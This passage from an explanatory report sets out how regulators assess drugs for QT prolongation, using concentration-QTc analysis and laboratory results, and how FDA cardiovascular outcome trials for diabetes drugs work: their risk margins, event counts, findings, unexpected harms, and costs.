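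The largest of several uncertain estimates is too high on average. If a drug had no effect, the largest of ten independent estimates, each with a standard error of 2 milliseconds, would average about 3 milliseconds. The ICH warns of the same problem with individual volunteers, whose highest reading of the day will almost always exceed a single baseline reading even if they took placebo.

A sponsor can reduce the problem by enrolling more people, but halving the standard error takes about four times as many. Small studies are nearly useless with this method. If the standard error were 4 milliseconds, a drug with no effect would pass at all ten of ten independent time points only about 11 per cent of the time.

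### Concentration-QTc analysis

The standard analysis also uses little of what the sponsor knows about the drug. Readings at two and four hours both contain information about how QTc responds to the amount of drug in the blood, but the standard analysis tests each hour separately. Concentration-QTc analysis combines all the readings in one model, pairing each with a blood sample taken at about the same time.

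Molana, Esmaily and Mohammadnezhad (2026), in *Clinical pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationships between drug exposure and the QT/QTc interval*, list the terms of the common model, which Christine Garnett and colleagues set out in a white paper. In simplified form it is:

ΔQTc = a + b × treatment + c × concentration + time effect + e × (baseline − average baseline) + error

ΔQTc is the change from the volunteer's own baseline. Treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, and the time effect captures the normal changes over the day. The full model also lets *a* and *c* differ between volunteers. Subtracting the placebo prediction leaves a straight line:

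ΔΔQTc = b + c × concentration

If the model fits, *b* should be close to zero, because a drug should have no effect before it reaches the blood. In another invented example, *b* is 0.5 milliseconds and *c* is 0.01 milliseconds for each nanogram per millilitre.

| Situation | Concentration (ng/mL) | Predicted effect (ms) | Standard error | Upper limit (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dose | 250 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
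| Normal dose in severe kidney disease | 500 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| High dose in the trial | 1,000 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The regulator applies the 10-millisecond limit at the highest concentration that patients are likely to reach, which the FDA calls the high clinical exposure. In this example that concentration is 500, so the drug passes with an upper bound of 7.6 milliseconds. If the sponsor later found that another medicine raised the concentration to 1,000, the model would already show that patients taking both drugs needed closer monitoring.

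According to *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development*, the method became a regular part of thorough QT studies in 2006, but at first only as a secondary analysis. The FDA formed a specialist team that year to review QT data. By 2015 the team had analysed nearly 400 thorough QT studies, which gave it an unusually large body of evidence on how the method performed.

The main evidence that small studies can detect QTc prolongation came from a study designed to test this, which Darpo and colleagues reported in 2015. *Leveraging model-informed approaches for drug discovery and development in the cardiovascular space* describes how they tested five drugs that lengthened QTc and one that did not, using small groups as in an early phase 1 study, and classified all six correctly. *The Power of Phase I Studies to Detect Clinical Relevant QTc Prolongation* reports the method's error rates, estimated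 by repeatedly drawing small samples from three published thorough QT studies. With nine people on the drug and six on placebo, the analysis missed moxifloxacin's effect less than 5 per cent of the time, and it wrongly found an effect for a simulated drug that had none less than 5 per cent of the time.

In December 2015 the ICH revised its questions and answers on E14 to accept concentration-QTc analysis as the main basis for classifying a drug. The FDA implemented the change in 2016, as did the European Union through the EMA's *ICH guideline E14* (2016). Sponsors could then collect high-quality ECG tracings in the trials they were already running to find a tolerable dose, instead of conducting a dedicated QT study.

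Those early trials normally have no moxifloxacin group, so the revised text had to provide another way to show that they could detect an effect. The sponsor can omit the positive control if it has tested concentrations well above the high clinical exposure, commonly twice as high. If the effect rises in proportion to concentration, a drug that adds 5 milliseconds at the high clinical exposure will add about 10 at twice that level, which even a rather insensitive study has a good chance of detecting.

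Companies that still ran a thorough QT study could also make it smaller by using the new analysis. Ji and colleagues found that the median size of studies using it was 67 per cent smaller than that of studies using the old analysis when each treatment had its own group, and 35 per cent smaller in crossover designs.

The method depends on a simple relation between a drug's concentration and its effect, which some drugs lack. Ji and colleagues describe macimorelin, a drug for diagnosing growth hormone deficiency, whose effect on QTc came well after its concentration peaked. A model built only on the high dose in the thorough QT study would have predicted less effect at lower doses. Another trial showed that two lower doses produced the same pattern over time as the high one, so the model could have underestimated their effect. Repeated doses of the opioid oliceridine gradually lost their effect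 on QTc, and the antidepressant gepirone had less effect on the seventh day than on the first, despite higher concentrations. Nobody has explained these cases. Analysts can usually spot a delay by plotting QTc against concentration as the drug enters and leaves the blood, but only if the trial covered enough doses and hours. Of the 70 FDA-reviewed reports in which a drug lengthened QTc, 14 per cent had a delay that ruled out a concentration-QTc model. In another 9 per cent, QTc did not rise consistently with concentration.

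### Letting negative laboratory results count

Many drugs are hard to give at twice the high clinical exposure, because volunteers cannot tolerate the dose or the gut stops absorbing more. Lester cites FDA data showing that only 42 per cent of the QT studies submitted between 2016 and 2020 reached that level. Until 2022, sponsors whose studies did not reach it generally had to run a study with a positive control.

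The 2022 questions and answers let sponsors test only up to the high clinical exposure in people if a well-run laboratory hERG experiment indicates low risk and an animal study finds no QTc lengthening at concentrations that cover that exposure. Specialists call these two results together a "double negative". The human trial must still show an upper limit below 10 milliseconds for QTc lengthening.

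The FDA concluded that the evidence on nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of the Covid-19 treatment Paxlovid, was as good as a thorough QT study. The drug's QT study included only ten healthy people, and their blood levels reached 1.5 times the high clinical exposure, which was too low to do without a positive control. But nirmatrelvir barely blocked the hERG channel at the highest concentration the laboratory tried. The concentration needed to block half the channels was estimated to be at least 173 times the level in patients, compared with 22 times for moxifloxacin and 3 times for the nausea drug ondansetron. Monkeys showed no QT prolongation at twice the high clinical exposure.

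The 2022 text also changed the rules for drugs that sponsors can test only in patients, such as many cancer drugs. Without placebo or a positive control, an upper limit below 10 milliseconds shows only that an average effect as large as 20 milliseconds is unlikely. A double negative can now support the stronger conclusion that the drug has a low likelihood of causing arrhythmias through delayed recovery. But the animal study has to be as sensitive as a thorough QT study, and by June 2025 no sponsor had reached that conclusion this way.

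Laboratory and animal tests can miss drugs that prolong the QT interval in people, which is a serious objection to relying on negative results. *Modelling of clinical TQT studies outcomes from preclinical cardiovascular safety pharmacology studies* re-examines a database of 150 drugs, 43 of which were positive in thorough QT studies. The earlier laboratory and animal tests had missed 28 of those 43 (65 per cent), even at concentrations up to 30 times those at which the drug affected people. Sips and colleagues, by contrast, cite a review in which animal studies, especially in dogs, predicted the human result with 90 per cent accuracy. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though differences in the quality and sensitivity of the older experiments probably explain part of the gap.

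The objection is not decisive, because the 2022 scheme still requires human testing after a clean laboratory result. The laboratory evidence replaces only the positive control and the very high dose. A drug like the 28 that laboratory testing missed would still have to show an upper limit below 10 milliseconds in people at the highest concentration likely in practice. The remaining danger is that a small trial with no positive control misses a modest effect that the animals also failed to show. Regulators have tried to reduce this danger by setting standards for the experiments. For instance, the laboratory must compare a new drug's margin with those of drugs known to cause torsade, tested in the same way.

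### How often companies still run a dedicated study

At the FDA, thorough QT studies fell from 75 per cent of all QT reports in 2016 to 47 per cent in 2017, and were at 41 per cent in 2023. The share of reports that used early trials instead rose from 6 to 39 per cent between 2016 and 2023. Sips and colleagues misread the 34-percentage-point fall in the share of thorough QT studies as a 34 per cent reduction in their number. Ji and colleagues say that the number stayed fairly stable while the total number of reports grew.

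Many sponsors run a thorough QT study without asking to use early trials instead, as happened with 72 per cent of the 134 studies that companies ran in 2016 or later. In the other 38 cases the sponsor did ask. The FDA refused 36 of those requests, most often because the volunteers' blood levels had not been high enough, and agreed to two, though the companies ran the study anyway. These figures can't show how often the FDA refuses such requests overall, because a company whose request succeeded would normally skip the study and so not appear among the 134.

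The European figures cover a different stage, when companies ask the EMA for advice on their plans. *Model Informed Assessment of QT prolongation during drug development*, by Djokoto, Dogné and Musuamba, reviewed advice from January 2022 to January 2025 and found 70 explicit questions about QT testing. The EMA gave an unsupportive answer to 13 of them, most often because of the study's design or the interpretation of the QTc data. In the team's later five-year review, reported by Sips and colleagues, 81 per cent of 110 requests sought to skip a dedicated study, mostly on the basis of concentration-QTc analysis. The EMA endorsed 70 per cent of the requests and another 9 per cent with conditions. A common reason for rejection was again that the tested concentrations were too close to those in patients.

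## Testing diabetes drugs for heart attacks and strokes

Sponsors of diabetes drugs had to count heart attacks because no heart tracing or blood test could stand in for them the way QTc stands in for torsade. In its December 2008 guidance, the FDA asked sponsors to record heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes, which cardiologists together call major adverse cardiovascular events, or MACE. Sponsors could add other events, such as hospital admission for unstable angina, a chest pain that often comes before a heart attack. A cardiovascular outcome trial is a large trial that compares the rate of these events in patients taking a drug with the rate in a comparison group.

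### Two margins

The FDA set two risk margins for the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of event rates. Each approval also depended on the drug's benefits outweighing its other risks.

| Upper limit when the sponsor applies | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The sponsor needs more events before applying, if necessary from a large safety trial |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but the sponsor must generally run a trial afterwards to bring the limit below 1.3 |
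| Below 1.3 | The FDA can approve the drug, and a further trial is generally unnecessary |

The FDA did not explain either number in the guidance, though 1.3 is in the middle of the range that most of its advisers had thought reasonable. The looser margin was meant to save time, since a sponsor could meet it with a fifth as many events as the stricter one required. A drug as dangerous as muraglitazar had appeared to be, with a ratio of 2.23, would almost certainly have failed to meet even that margin.

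The FDA also wrote that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8. A sponsor would need about 480 events to get that result, and the lower limit would then be above 1.25. The drug would meet the margin even though the data showed it was harmful.

### How many events a trial needs

The number of events follows from the margin. Suppose a trial records *d* events, split about evenly between two equal groups. The standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is then about 2/√*d*, and the drug passes a margin *M* if:

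ln(estimated ratio) + 1.96 × 2/√*d* < ln(*M*)

If the drug truly has no effect, the logarithm of the estimate varies around zero. In 90 per cent of trials it will be below 1.28 × 2/√*d*. A sponsor that wants a 90 per cent chance of passing must therefore make sure that an estimate as high as that would still pass, which gives:

*d* = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *M*)²

For a margin of 1.8, ln *M* is 0.588 and the sponsor needs 122 events. For 1.3, ln *M* is 0.262 and the sponsor needs 611, using the more exact 1.2816 in place of 1.28. The table assumes that 3 per cent of patients have an event each year. Its last column, calculated with the same formula, gives the chance that a drug that truly raises the risk by 20 per cent would pass.

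| Margin | Events | Patient-years | Highest estimate that passes | Chance of passing if the true ratio is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 | 1.17 | 43% |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 | 17% |

The test before approval could rule out only large increases in risk, so the FDA was relying on the later trial to catch a moderately harmful drug. Even that trial would pass about one in six drugs with a true ratio of 1.2. The trial needs fewer events if the drug protects the heart. With a true ratio of 0.87, about 260 events would give the same 90 per cent chance of excluding a ratio of 1.3.

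### Collecting the events

Because the precision of the result depends on the number of events, sponsors ran event-driven trials, which continue until investigators have recorded a planned number of events. *Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Marso, Bain and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for SUSTAIN-6, a trial designed to exclude a hazard ratio of 1.8. The investigators assumed that 1.98 per cent of patients would have an event each year and planned to follow them for 2.1 years on average. Allowing for some dropouts, they needed 3,260 patients to reach 122 events. The trial was to last until it had 122 events and the last patient had been followed for two years. Events were about twice as frequent as expected, and the trial finished with 254.

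Sponsors can collect events fastest by enrolling people who are likely to have them. The FDA asked sponsors to include older patients, patients with advanced disease and some with impaired kidneys, arguing that doctors would prescribe the drug to such people anyway. Some sponsors went much further. EXAMINE, the trial of alogliptin, enrolled only patients who had been hospitalised with a heart attack or unstable angina 15 to 90 days earlier. It recorded about 7.7 events per 100 patient-years, roughly twice the rate in SAVOR, the saxagliptin trial. At that rate a sponsor needs about 8,000 patient-years to collect 611 events, instead of 20,000. Goldfine had hesitated to expose such patients to an untested drug, and alogliptin's sponsor was enrolling them before the FDA had approved the drug.

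The FDA also asked for an independent committee to judge each suspected event without knowing which treatment the patient had taken. In SAVOR, specialists in heart and pancreatic disease did this for every event in the main analysis (Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues, 2013, *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*). Staff at the trial sites looked for possible events using agreed triggers, filled in dedicated forms and sent the committee a package of evidence.

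Careful judging of events matters more in a trial meant to exclude harm than in one meant to prove a benefit. Errors usually make the groups look more alike, which works against a sponsor trying to prove a benefit but helps one trying to exclude harm. Suppose a drug raises the rate of real heart attacks by 40 per cent, but 30 per cent of the recorded events in the comparison group are false alarms, which occur at the same rate in both groups. The observed ratio shrinks from 1.4 to 1.28. Patients who stop taking the drug also make the groups look more alike. In SAVOR, 18 per cent of patients on saxagliptin and 21 per cent on placebo stopped early, so the investigators repeated the analysis using only events that occurred during treatment or within 30 days of the last dose. The ratio was 1.03 instead of 1.00, a reassuringly small change.

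Patients in both the drug and placebo groups continued their ordinary diabetes care, and doctors could add other drugs if blood sugar was too high, with a few exceptions such as drugs closely related to the one on trial. According to *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* (Schnell, Rydén and colleagues, 2016), the aim was to keep blood sugar similar in both groups, so that any difference in heart attacks would come from the drug and not from better blood sugar control. In SAVOR, the final average HbA1c was 7.7 per cent on saxagliptin and 7.9 per cent on placebo. One drawback is that the placebo group may take more of some other drug that affects the heart. In SUSTAIN-6, for example, patients on placebo started insulin more than twice as often as those on semaglutide.

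### Four ways to meet the first margin

The FDA let sponsors choose how to rule out a risk ratio of 1.8, and their methods varied. FDA reviewers Tania Condarco and Mahtab Niyyati presented four examples of these methods at the 2018 meeting that Chong introduced.

| Drug | Source of the events | Patients | Events | Hazard ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dapagliflozin | Phase 2 and 3 trials combined | 9,339 | 178 | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.09) |
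| Canagliflozin | Phase 2 and 3 trials, plus an early look at a running outcome trial | 9,723 | 201 | 0.91 (0.68 to 1.22) |
| Alogliptin | An early look at a running outcome trial | 2,134 | 83 | 0.81 (0.44 to 1.50) |
| Semaglutide | A separate, fairly small outcome trial | 3,297 | 254 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) |

Combining ordinary trials was the cheapest option, because the sponsor had to run them anyway. The FDA wanted a statistical plan for combining them and expected the trials to last longer than the usual three to six months, perhaps two years or more. It also asked analysts to compare patients within each trial before combining results. If one trial had enrolled sicker patients and assigned most of them to the new drug, adding up the events across trials would make the drug look dangerous.

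Canagliflozin's sponsor could not have relied on its ordinary trials, which supplied only 40 of the 201 events. The other 161 came from its outcome trial, CANVAS, which was still running. Alogliptin's earlier application had contained only 18 events, so its sponsor also used data from an outcome trial in progress, EXAMINE. The confidence interval for alogliptin is wide partly because it is a 99.5 per cent interval. Analysing the data several times gives more chances of a favourable result by luck, so each early analysis has to meet a stricter standard. For the same reason, EXAMINE's final analysis used a 98 per cent interval rather than a 95 per cent one.

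Three of the four upper limits were already below 1.3, so under the guidance these drugs would not generally have needed another trial. Dapagliflozin's sponsor ran one anyway, called DECLARE. *Clinical implications of cardiovascular outcome trials in type 2 diabetes* (Mellbin, Wang and Rydén, 2019) reports that it enrolled 17,160 patients and gave a ratio of 0.93 (interval 0.84 to 1.03). The final ratios for canagliflozin and alogliptin were 0.86 and 0.96. All three ratios fall within the drugs' pre-approval intervals, although the final counts for canagliflozin and alogliptin include the early events.

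An early combined analysis of saxagliptin, with only 40 events, suggested a benefit. Its upper limit of about 1.0 would have met both margins on its own, but the benefit did not reappear in SAVOR.

### What the trials found

Condarco and Niyyati also summarised the large trials. The table adds corrected figures for EXSCEL, because their slide gives the number of events in the exenatide group, 839, as the total. Saxagliptin, alogliptin and sitagliptin are DPP-4 inhibitors, which slow the breakdown of GLP-1, a gut hormone that prompts the body to release insulin. Lixisenatide, liraglutide, semaglutide and exenatide imitate GLP-1. Empagliflozin and canagliflozin, like dapagliflozin, are SGLT-2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine.

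| Trial | Drug | Patients | Average follow-up (years) | Events, drug v placebo | Hazard ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR | Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 2.1 | 613 v 609 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| EXAMINE | Alogliptin | 5,380 | 1.5 | 305 v 316 | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.16) |
| TECOS | Sitagliptin | 14,671 | 3.0 | 839 v 851 | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) |
| ELIXA | Lixisenatide | 6,068 | 2.1 | 406 v 399 | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) |
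| LEADER | Liraglutide | 9,340 | 3.8 | 608 v 694 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) |
| SUSTAIN-6 | Semaglutide | 3,297 | 2.1 | 108 v 146 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) |
| EXSCEL | Exenatide, weekly | 14,752 | 3.2 | 839 v 905 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.00) |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME | Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 3.1 | 490 v 282 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| CANVAS | Canagliflozin | 10,142 | 3.6 | 1,011 in total | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.97) |

EMPA-REG OUTCOME assigned two patients to empagliflozin for every one on placebo, so its event counts look uneven. The outcomes in TECOS and ELIXA also included hospital admissions for unstable angina. The CANVAS row combines two trials, as their investigators had planned. The rates were 26.9 events per 1,000 patient-years on canagliflozin and 31.5 on placebo.

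The highest upper limit is 1.17, below 1.3. The nine trials recorded 9,421 events in about 87,000 patients, compared with 96 events in total in the three applications under review in 2008. For these drugs, the trials largely answered the FDA's question.

Four of the upper limits are also below 1, which means that patients on those drugs had fewer events, by a margin that chance would not easily explain. The safety trials showed this, so no separate trials were needed. The LEADER and SAVOR investigators had specified in advance that they would test whether the drug was better than placebo only if it first proved acceptably safe. Testing in this order keeps the risk of a false positive at the usual level. The SUSTAIN-6 investigators had not planned to test for a benefit, so their finding is weaker evidence. Their estimate is also imprecise because the trial recorded only 254 events, and semaglutide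 might reduce the risk by anything from 5 to 42 per cent.

The combined result conceals large differences between the outcomes that make it up. Schnell and colleagues collected the hazard ratios for each.

| Outcome | Saxagliptin | Empagliflozin | Liraglutide | Semaglutide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Heart attack | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Stroke | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
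| Hospital admission for heart failure | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.11 |

Empagliflozin reduced deaths by more than a third but may have had no effect on strokes, or increased them slightly. Semaglutide had little effect on deaths but appeared to prevent strokes. These differences would matter to someone choosing between two drugs with similar overall ratios.

Lower blood sugar cannot explain why empagliflozin reduced deaths. Mellbin and colleagues point out that the drug reduced HbA1c by only 0.24 percentage points more than placebo, and that the fall in deaths appeared within about 15 weeks. They attribute much of the benefit to less heart failure, possibly because the drug makes the body lose salt and water. HbA1c results did not show this benefit, just as they had not shown the possible harms of some earlier diabetes drugs.

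### Different results for similar drugs

All four drugs that imitate GLP-1 met the 1.3 margin, but only liraglutide and semaglutide clearly reduced events. In its background document for the 2018 meeting, the FDA could not say whether the drugs really differed. ELIXA enrolled only patients who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina, and it was more than a year and a half shorter than LEADER. *Heterogeneity amongst GLP-1 RA cardiovascular outcome trials results* suggests that the results may differ partly because the trials defined existing heart disease differently. LEADER, for example, counted chronic kidney failure as heart disease.

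The drugs themselves also differ. In *GLP-1RAs in type 2 diabetes*, Sposito, Berwanger and colleagues (2018) report half-lives of two to three hours for lixisenatide, 10 to 12 hours for liraglutide and a week for semaglutide. Patients inject lixisenatide once a day, so they have little of it in their blood for much of the time. It also shares only about half of the human hormone's structure, while liraglutide shares 97 per cent.

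Chance could also explain the difference. If lixisenatide and liraglutide had the same effect, two trials with 805 and 1,302 events would still give hazard ratios at least as far apart as 1.02 and 0.87 about 8 per cent of the time. That is not quite enough evidence to conclude that the drugs differ, but a regulator could not safely assume that they are the same. Testing every product separately at least gave doctors a result for the drug they were prescribing.

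### Harms that nobody was looking for

The trials were also large enough to reveal harms outside MACE. In SAVOR, 289 patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.51). This was about one extra patient in every 140 over two years. Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, often develops without a new heart attack, so a trial that counted only MACE would have missed this harm.

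Adding heart failure to the combined outcome would not have revealed the increase in heart failure. The SAVOR investigators also measured a broader outcome that included heart failure, unstable angina and operations to reopen blocked arteries. It occurred in 1,059 patients on saxagliptin and 1,034 on placebo, a ratio of 1.02, because the extra heart failure was hidden by many events that the drug did not affect. The investigators noticed the increase only because they also reported each outcome separately.

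Whether other DPP-4 inhibitors share the problem is disputed. In EXAMINE, the ratio for heart failure with alogliptin was 1.19, but the interval ran from 0.90 to 1.58, which is consistent with no effect or with a larger one than saxagliptin's. In TECOS, the ratio for sitagliptin was 1.00, with an upper limit of 1.20. Mellbin and colleagues report that the FDA still issued a heart failure warning for the whole class in 2017, and they say applying it to sitagliptin was unfair. They have a good case, because TECOS excluded an increase as large as the one in SAVOR. The same argument doesn't apply to alogliptin, because EXAMINE was too short to settle the matter.

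The unexpected harm in CANVAS was amputation, mostly of toes and parts of the foot. Patients had 6.3 amputations per 1,000 patient-years on canagliflozin and 3.4 on placebo. EMPA-REG OUTCOME found no excess with empagliflozin, but the two trials recorded amputations differently, and CANVAS patients had taken their drug for longer. The FDA could not tell whether the results differed because of the drugs or because of the trials.

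In SUSTAIN-6, 50 patients on semaglutide and 29 on placebo had serious complications of diabetic eye disease, such as bleeding inside the eye or the need for laser treatment (hazard ratio 1.76, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.78). The difference appeared very early in the trial, and 66 of the 79 affected patients already had eye disease when they enrolled. Marso and colleagues note that a rapid fall in blood sugar can worsen eye disease in type 1 diabetes, but they could not rule out a direct effect of the drug.

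This finding is awkward for the FDA, which approves diabetes drugs on the assumption that lowering HbA1c protects small vessels such as those in the eye. Semaglutide lowered HbA1c by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points more than placebo, but over two years patients taking it had more eye complications, though fewer kidney complications. Semaglutide could still benefit the eyes in the long term, but a two-year trial is too short to show this.

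Investigators who examine dozens of outcomes will find some differences by chance. In LEADER, 13 patients on liraglutide developed pancreatic cancer, compared with 5 on placebo. In SUSTAIN-6, which tested the closely related drug semaglutide, the numbers were 1 and 4. Either result alone might have raised alarm or hope, but together they suggest very little. The heart failure and eye findings rest on more events, but the investigators had not adjusted their statistics for the number of outcomes examined. All of these harms are best regarded as safety signals, and most came from a single trial.

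### When interim results leak

When a sponsor seeks approval using early results from an ongoing trial, the sponsor and the FDA must see those results to decide whether the drug has met the first margin. But the trial must then continue for years, and it works best if patients, doctors and most of the sponsor's staff do not know the results.

LIGHT, an outcome trial of the obesity drug naltrexone-bupropion, showed the danger of disclosing interim results. The FDA had asked the sponsor, Orexigen, to rule out a hazard ratio of 2.0 before approval and 1.4 afterwards. After a quarter of the planned 378 events, 35 patients on the drug and 59 on placebo had had an event, giving a hazard ratio of 0.59 (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.90). The FDA approved the drug in September 2014. In March 2015 Orexigen disclosed the interim result in a filing for investors, in connection with a patent on using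 the drug to reduce heart risk.

The apparent benefit had already started to disappear. The second quarter of the planned events included 55 on the drug and 43 on placebo, which raised the overall ratio to 0.88. The trial's academic leaders, headed by Nissen, recommended stopping it because the disclosure had compromised it. When it closed, with 243 events, the ratio was 0.95. The trial was set up to test the 1.4 margin, and the investigators concluded that they could no longer do so as planned.

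A leak damages the trial even if no patient learns which treatment they are taking. People who believe a drug prevents heart attacks may leave the trial to get it from their own doctor, and doctors may hesitate to keep patients on what could be a placebo. Anyone who stops the assigned treatment makes the two groups more alike, which favours the drug in a trial meant to exclude harm. The leaked number is also likely to be wrong. With 94 events, a drug that has no effect will produce a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25 more than a quarter of the time.

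The approval process created a similar risk for diabetes trials, because the FDA normally publishes its reviews after approving a drug, and these can include interim results from a trial that is still running. The interim figure for canagliflozin comes from an FDA review dated March 2013, four years before the CANVAS results appeared. The FDA can limit the damage by letting only a small, separate team see the interim data and by announcing only that the drug met the margin, though doctors and investors will want the number. Semaglutide's sponsor finished a small trial before applying, so there were no interim results to leak. If that trial had failed to rule out a risk ratio of 1.3, the sponsor would have had to run a second, large trial.

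### Short trials and unusual patients

Patients may take a diabetes drug for decades, but average follow-up in the nine trials ranged from 1.5 to 3.8 years. The event-driven design encourages short trials, because a sponsor that enrols people at high risk reaches the required number of events sooner. Average follow-up in EXAMINE was a year and a half, less than the two years the FDA had suggested. Yanoff warned in slides for the 2018 meeting that a very large but short trial would not identify some drug-related risks. A short trial could also make a drug look worse than it is if the drug carries some early risk but does good over the long term.

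The United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study shows how slowly such effects can appear. After ten years, patients whose blood sugar doctors had controlled intensively with sulfonylureas or insulin did not have significantly less large-vessel disease. Ten years after that, Mellbin and colleagues report, these patients had suffered 15 per cent fewer heart attacks and 13 per cent fewer deaths. None of the nine trials would have detected a harm that took as long to appear.

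The trial patients also differed from many people who take the drugs. Their average age was between 60 and 66, and 66 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the trial, already had cardiovascular disease. In the main saxagliptin trials before approval, the average age was about 54 and only 3 to 13 per cent had coronary artery disease. Schnell and colleagues think the focus on high-risk patients makes it harder to apply the results more widely. The FDA's approach depends on the hazard ratio being about the same in low-risk patients, which may not always be the case. In LEADER, the reduction in events appeared mainly in patients with established disease.

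If the ratio does carry over, healthier patients would suffer fewer extra events. A 30 per cent increase means nine extra events a year among 1,000 patients whose yearly risk is 3 per cent, and one or two among 1,000 whose risk is 0.5 per cent.

Good medical care may also conceal some harms. In SAVOR, 78 per cent of patients were taking statins, which lower cholesterol, and 75 per cent were taking aspirin. In EXAMINE, about 90 per cent took each. If a new diabetes drug damaged arteries by raising cholesterol, statins might cancel much of the effect during the trial, but patients not taking statins would not be protected.

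## Deciding whether to keep, change or drop the requirement

In the ten years after the FDA issued its 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs, no outcome trial found that a new drug caused more heart attacks and strokes. In October 2018 Robert Ratner, a diabetes specialist at Georgetown University, told the agency's advisers that the total had reached 26 trials with more than 190,000 patients, according to Healio's *FDA committee debates merit of CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018). He thought it was time to ask whether the policy was working.

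Trial results alone can't settle whether to keep, change or drop the requirement. A class-wide test also does good when a company drops a dangerous candidate because it expects the drug to fail, or when a trial finds an unexpected benefit. A regulator has to weigh the good the test does against the money spent, the delay and the useful drugs that companies gave up. The cost of a trial is easy to look up, but it is much harder to estimate how many drugs never reached one, and whether those drugs were dangerous or useful.

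### The price of preventing a death from torsade

*The cost-effectiveness of drug regulation* (Bouvy, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2012) used an economic model to assess E14, the QT guideline. It compared outcomes for users of an imaginary new antipsychotic that lengthens the QT interval, in the United States and Europe, with and without the guideline. In the model, the guideline cost about €2.4 million for each sudden cardiac death it prevented, and €187,000 for each quality-adjusted life year gained (a year of life, marked down if the person is in poor health).

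Dividing the first figure by the second shows that each prevented death counted for about 13 healthy years, so the poor result comes from the cost rather than from undervaluing the people saved. The largest part of the cost was the heart tracings for people taking the drug, not the thorough QT study, which a company runs once. Bouvy and colleagues varied several assumptions, and the guideline was not cost-effective under any of them. Health systems commonly refuse to pay so much per healthy year for a treatment. The extra cost would have to fall by almost three-quarters to bring the figure down to €50,000.

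The choice of example matters a good deal, because people often take antipsychotics for years and need many ECGs, whereas a patient on a week's antibiotics might need one or none. The hypothetical drug also had a positive result, as did only about one in six of the QT reports the FDA reviewed between 2016 and 2024. After a negative result there is no monitoring, so the study is the only expense, but it also prevents no deaths directly. A full account of E14 would add the cost of these negative studies.

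Doctors' response could also cost less than the model assumes if they reserved heart tracings for patients with heart disease, low potassium or an interacting medicine. That would probably reduce the cost by much more than the benefit. The usual limit on what a health system will pay may also be the wrong standard, because there is evidence that people value health gained from a treatment differently from health lost to a drug's side effects.

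Concentration-QTc analysis has made QT studies smaller and cheaper since 2015. Under the model, this should hardly change the result for a drug that lengthens the QT interval, because its users still need monitoring. The savings go mostly to sponsors of drugs found not to lengthen it.

### Compounds that companies abandoned over hERG

The model starts when a drug enters the market. Its main omission is therefore every compound, dangerous or harmless, that a company dropped in the laboratory for blocking the hERG channel.

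The benefit was probably large. Laboratory screening for hERG has effectively eliminated the risk of approving a drug that could cause torsade, according to *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology*, a review of efforts to use fewer animals in drug testing. It is unclear how much of this is due to the thorough QT study, because the ICH adopted a companion guideline on laboratory testing in the same year as E14, and companies had begun screening before either. But a company has more reason to screen early if it knows a positive result in people will cost it money later, so E14 probably deserves part of the credit.

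The harm is harder to estimate. The same review describes the screen as sensitive but not specific, so some drugs were thought to cause torsade when they posed no such risk. *Nonclinical cardiovascular safety of pitolisant*, a study of a narcolepsy drug, reports that a positive QT result in the laboratory or in people often ends a drug's development. The laboratory and animal tests of 150 drugs that missed so many positive results also raised many false alarms, according to *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development*. Verapamil blocks hERG but is safe, and it might well fail such a screen today.

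So the screens flag harmless compounds, and companies often drop flagged compounds. We can't tell from this how many of the dropped compounds would have become useful medicines. Fewer medicines are lost than compounds dropped, because a company can often replace a compound with a close relative that does not block the channel, as fexofenadine replaced terfenadine.

### What the diabetes trials cost

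Jennifer Green of Duke University told the 2018 panel that a large cardiovascular outcome trial can cost more than $500 million. For a trial the size of SAVOR, that is about $30,000 a patient. The $2 billion figure in slides from Duke Clinical Research Institute (2020) is less useful because it covers everything from a drug's discovery to its approval.

Applications also grew. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Regulations Doubles Review Time and Quadruples Trial Size for Diabetes Therapies* summarises a study by Viereck and Boudes of four drugs that act through gut hormones and that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2010. After the guidance, the number of randomised patients in an application rose more than 2.5 times and patient-years more than fourfold, while the FDA's reviews took more than twice as long. Policy & Medicine is hostile to the policy, and two drugs from before the guidance and two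 from after are weak evidence of a trend. Some growth in patient-years was to be expected, though, because the FDA had told sponsors to run longer trials in more patients.

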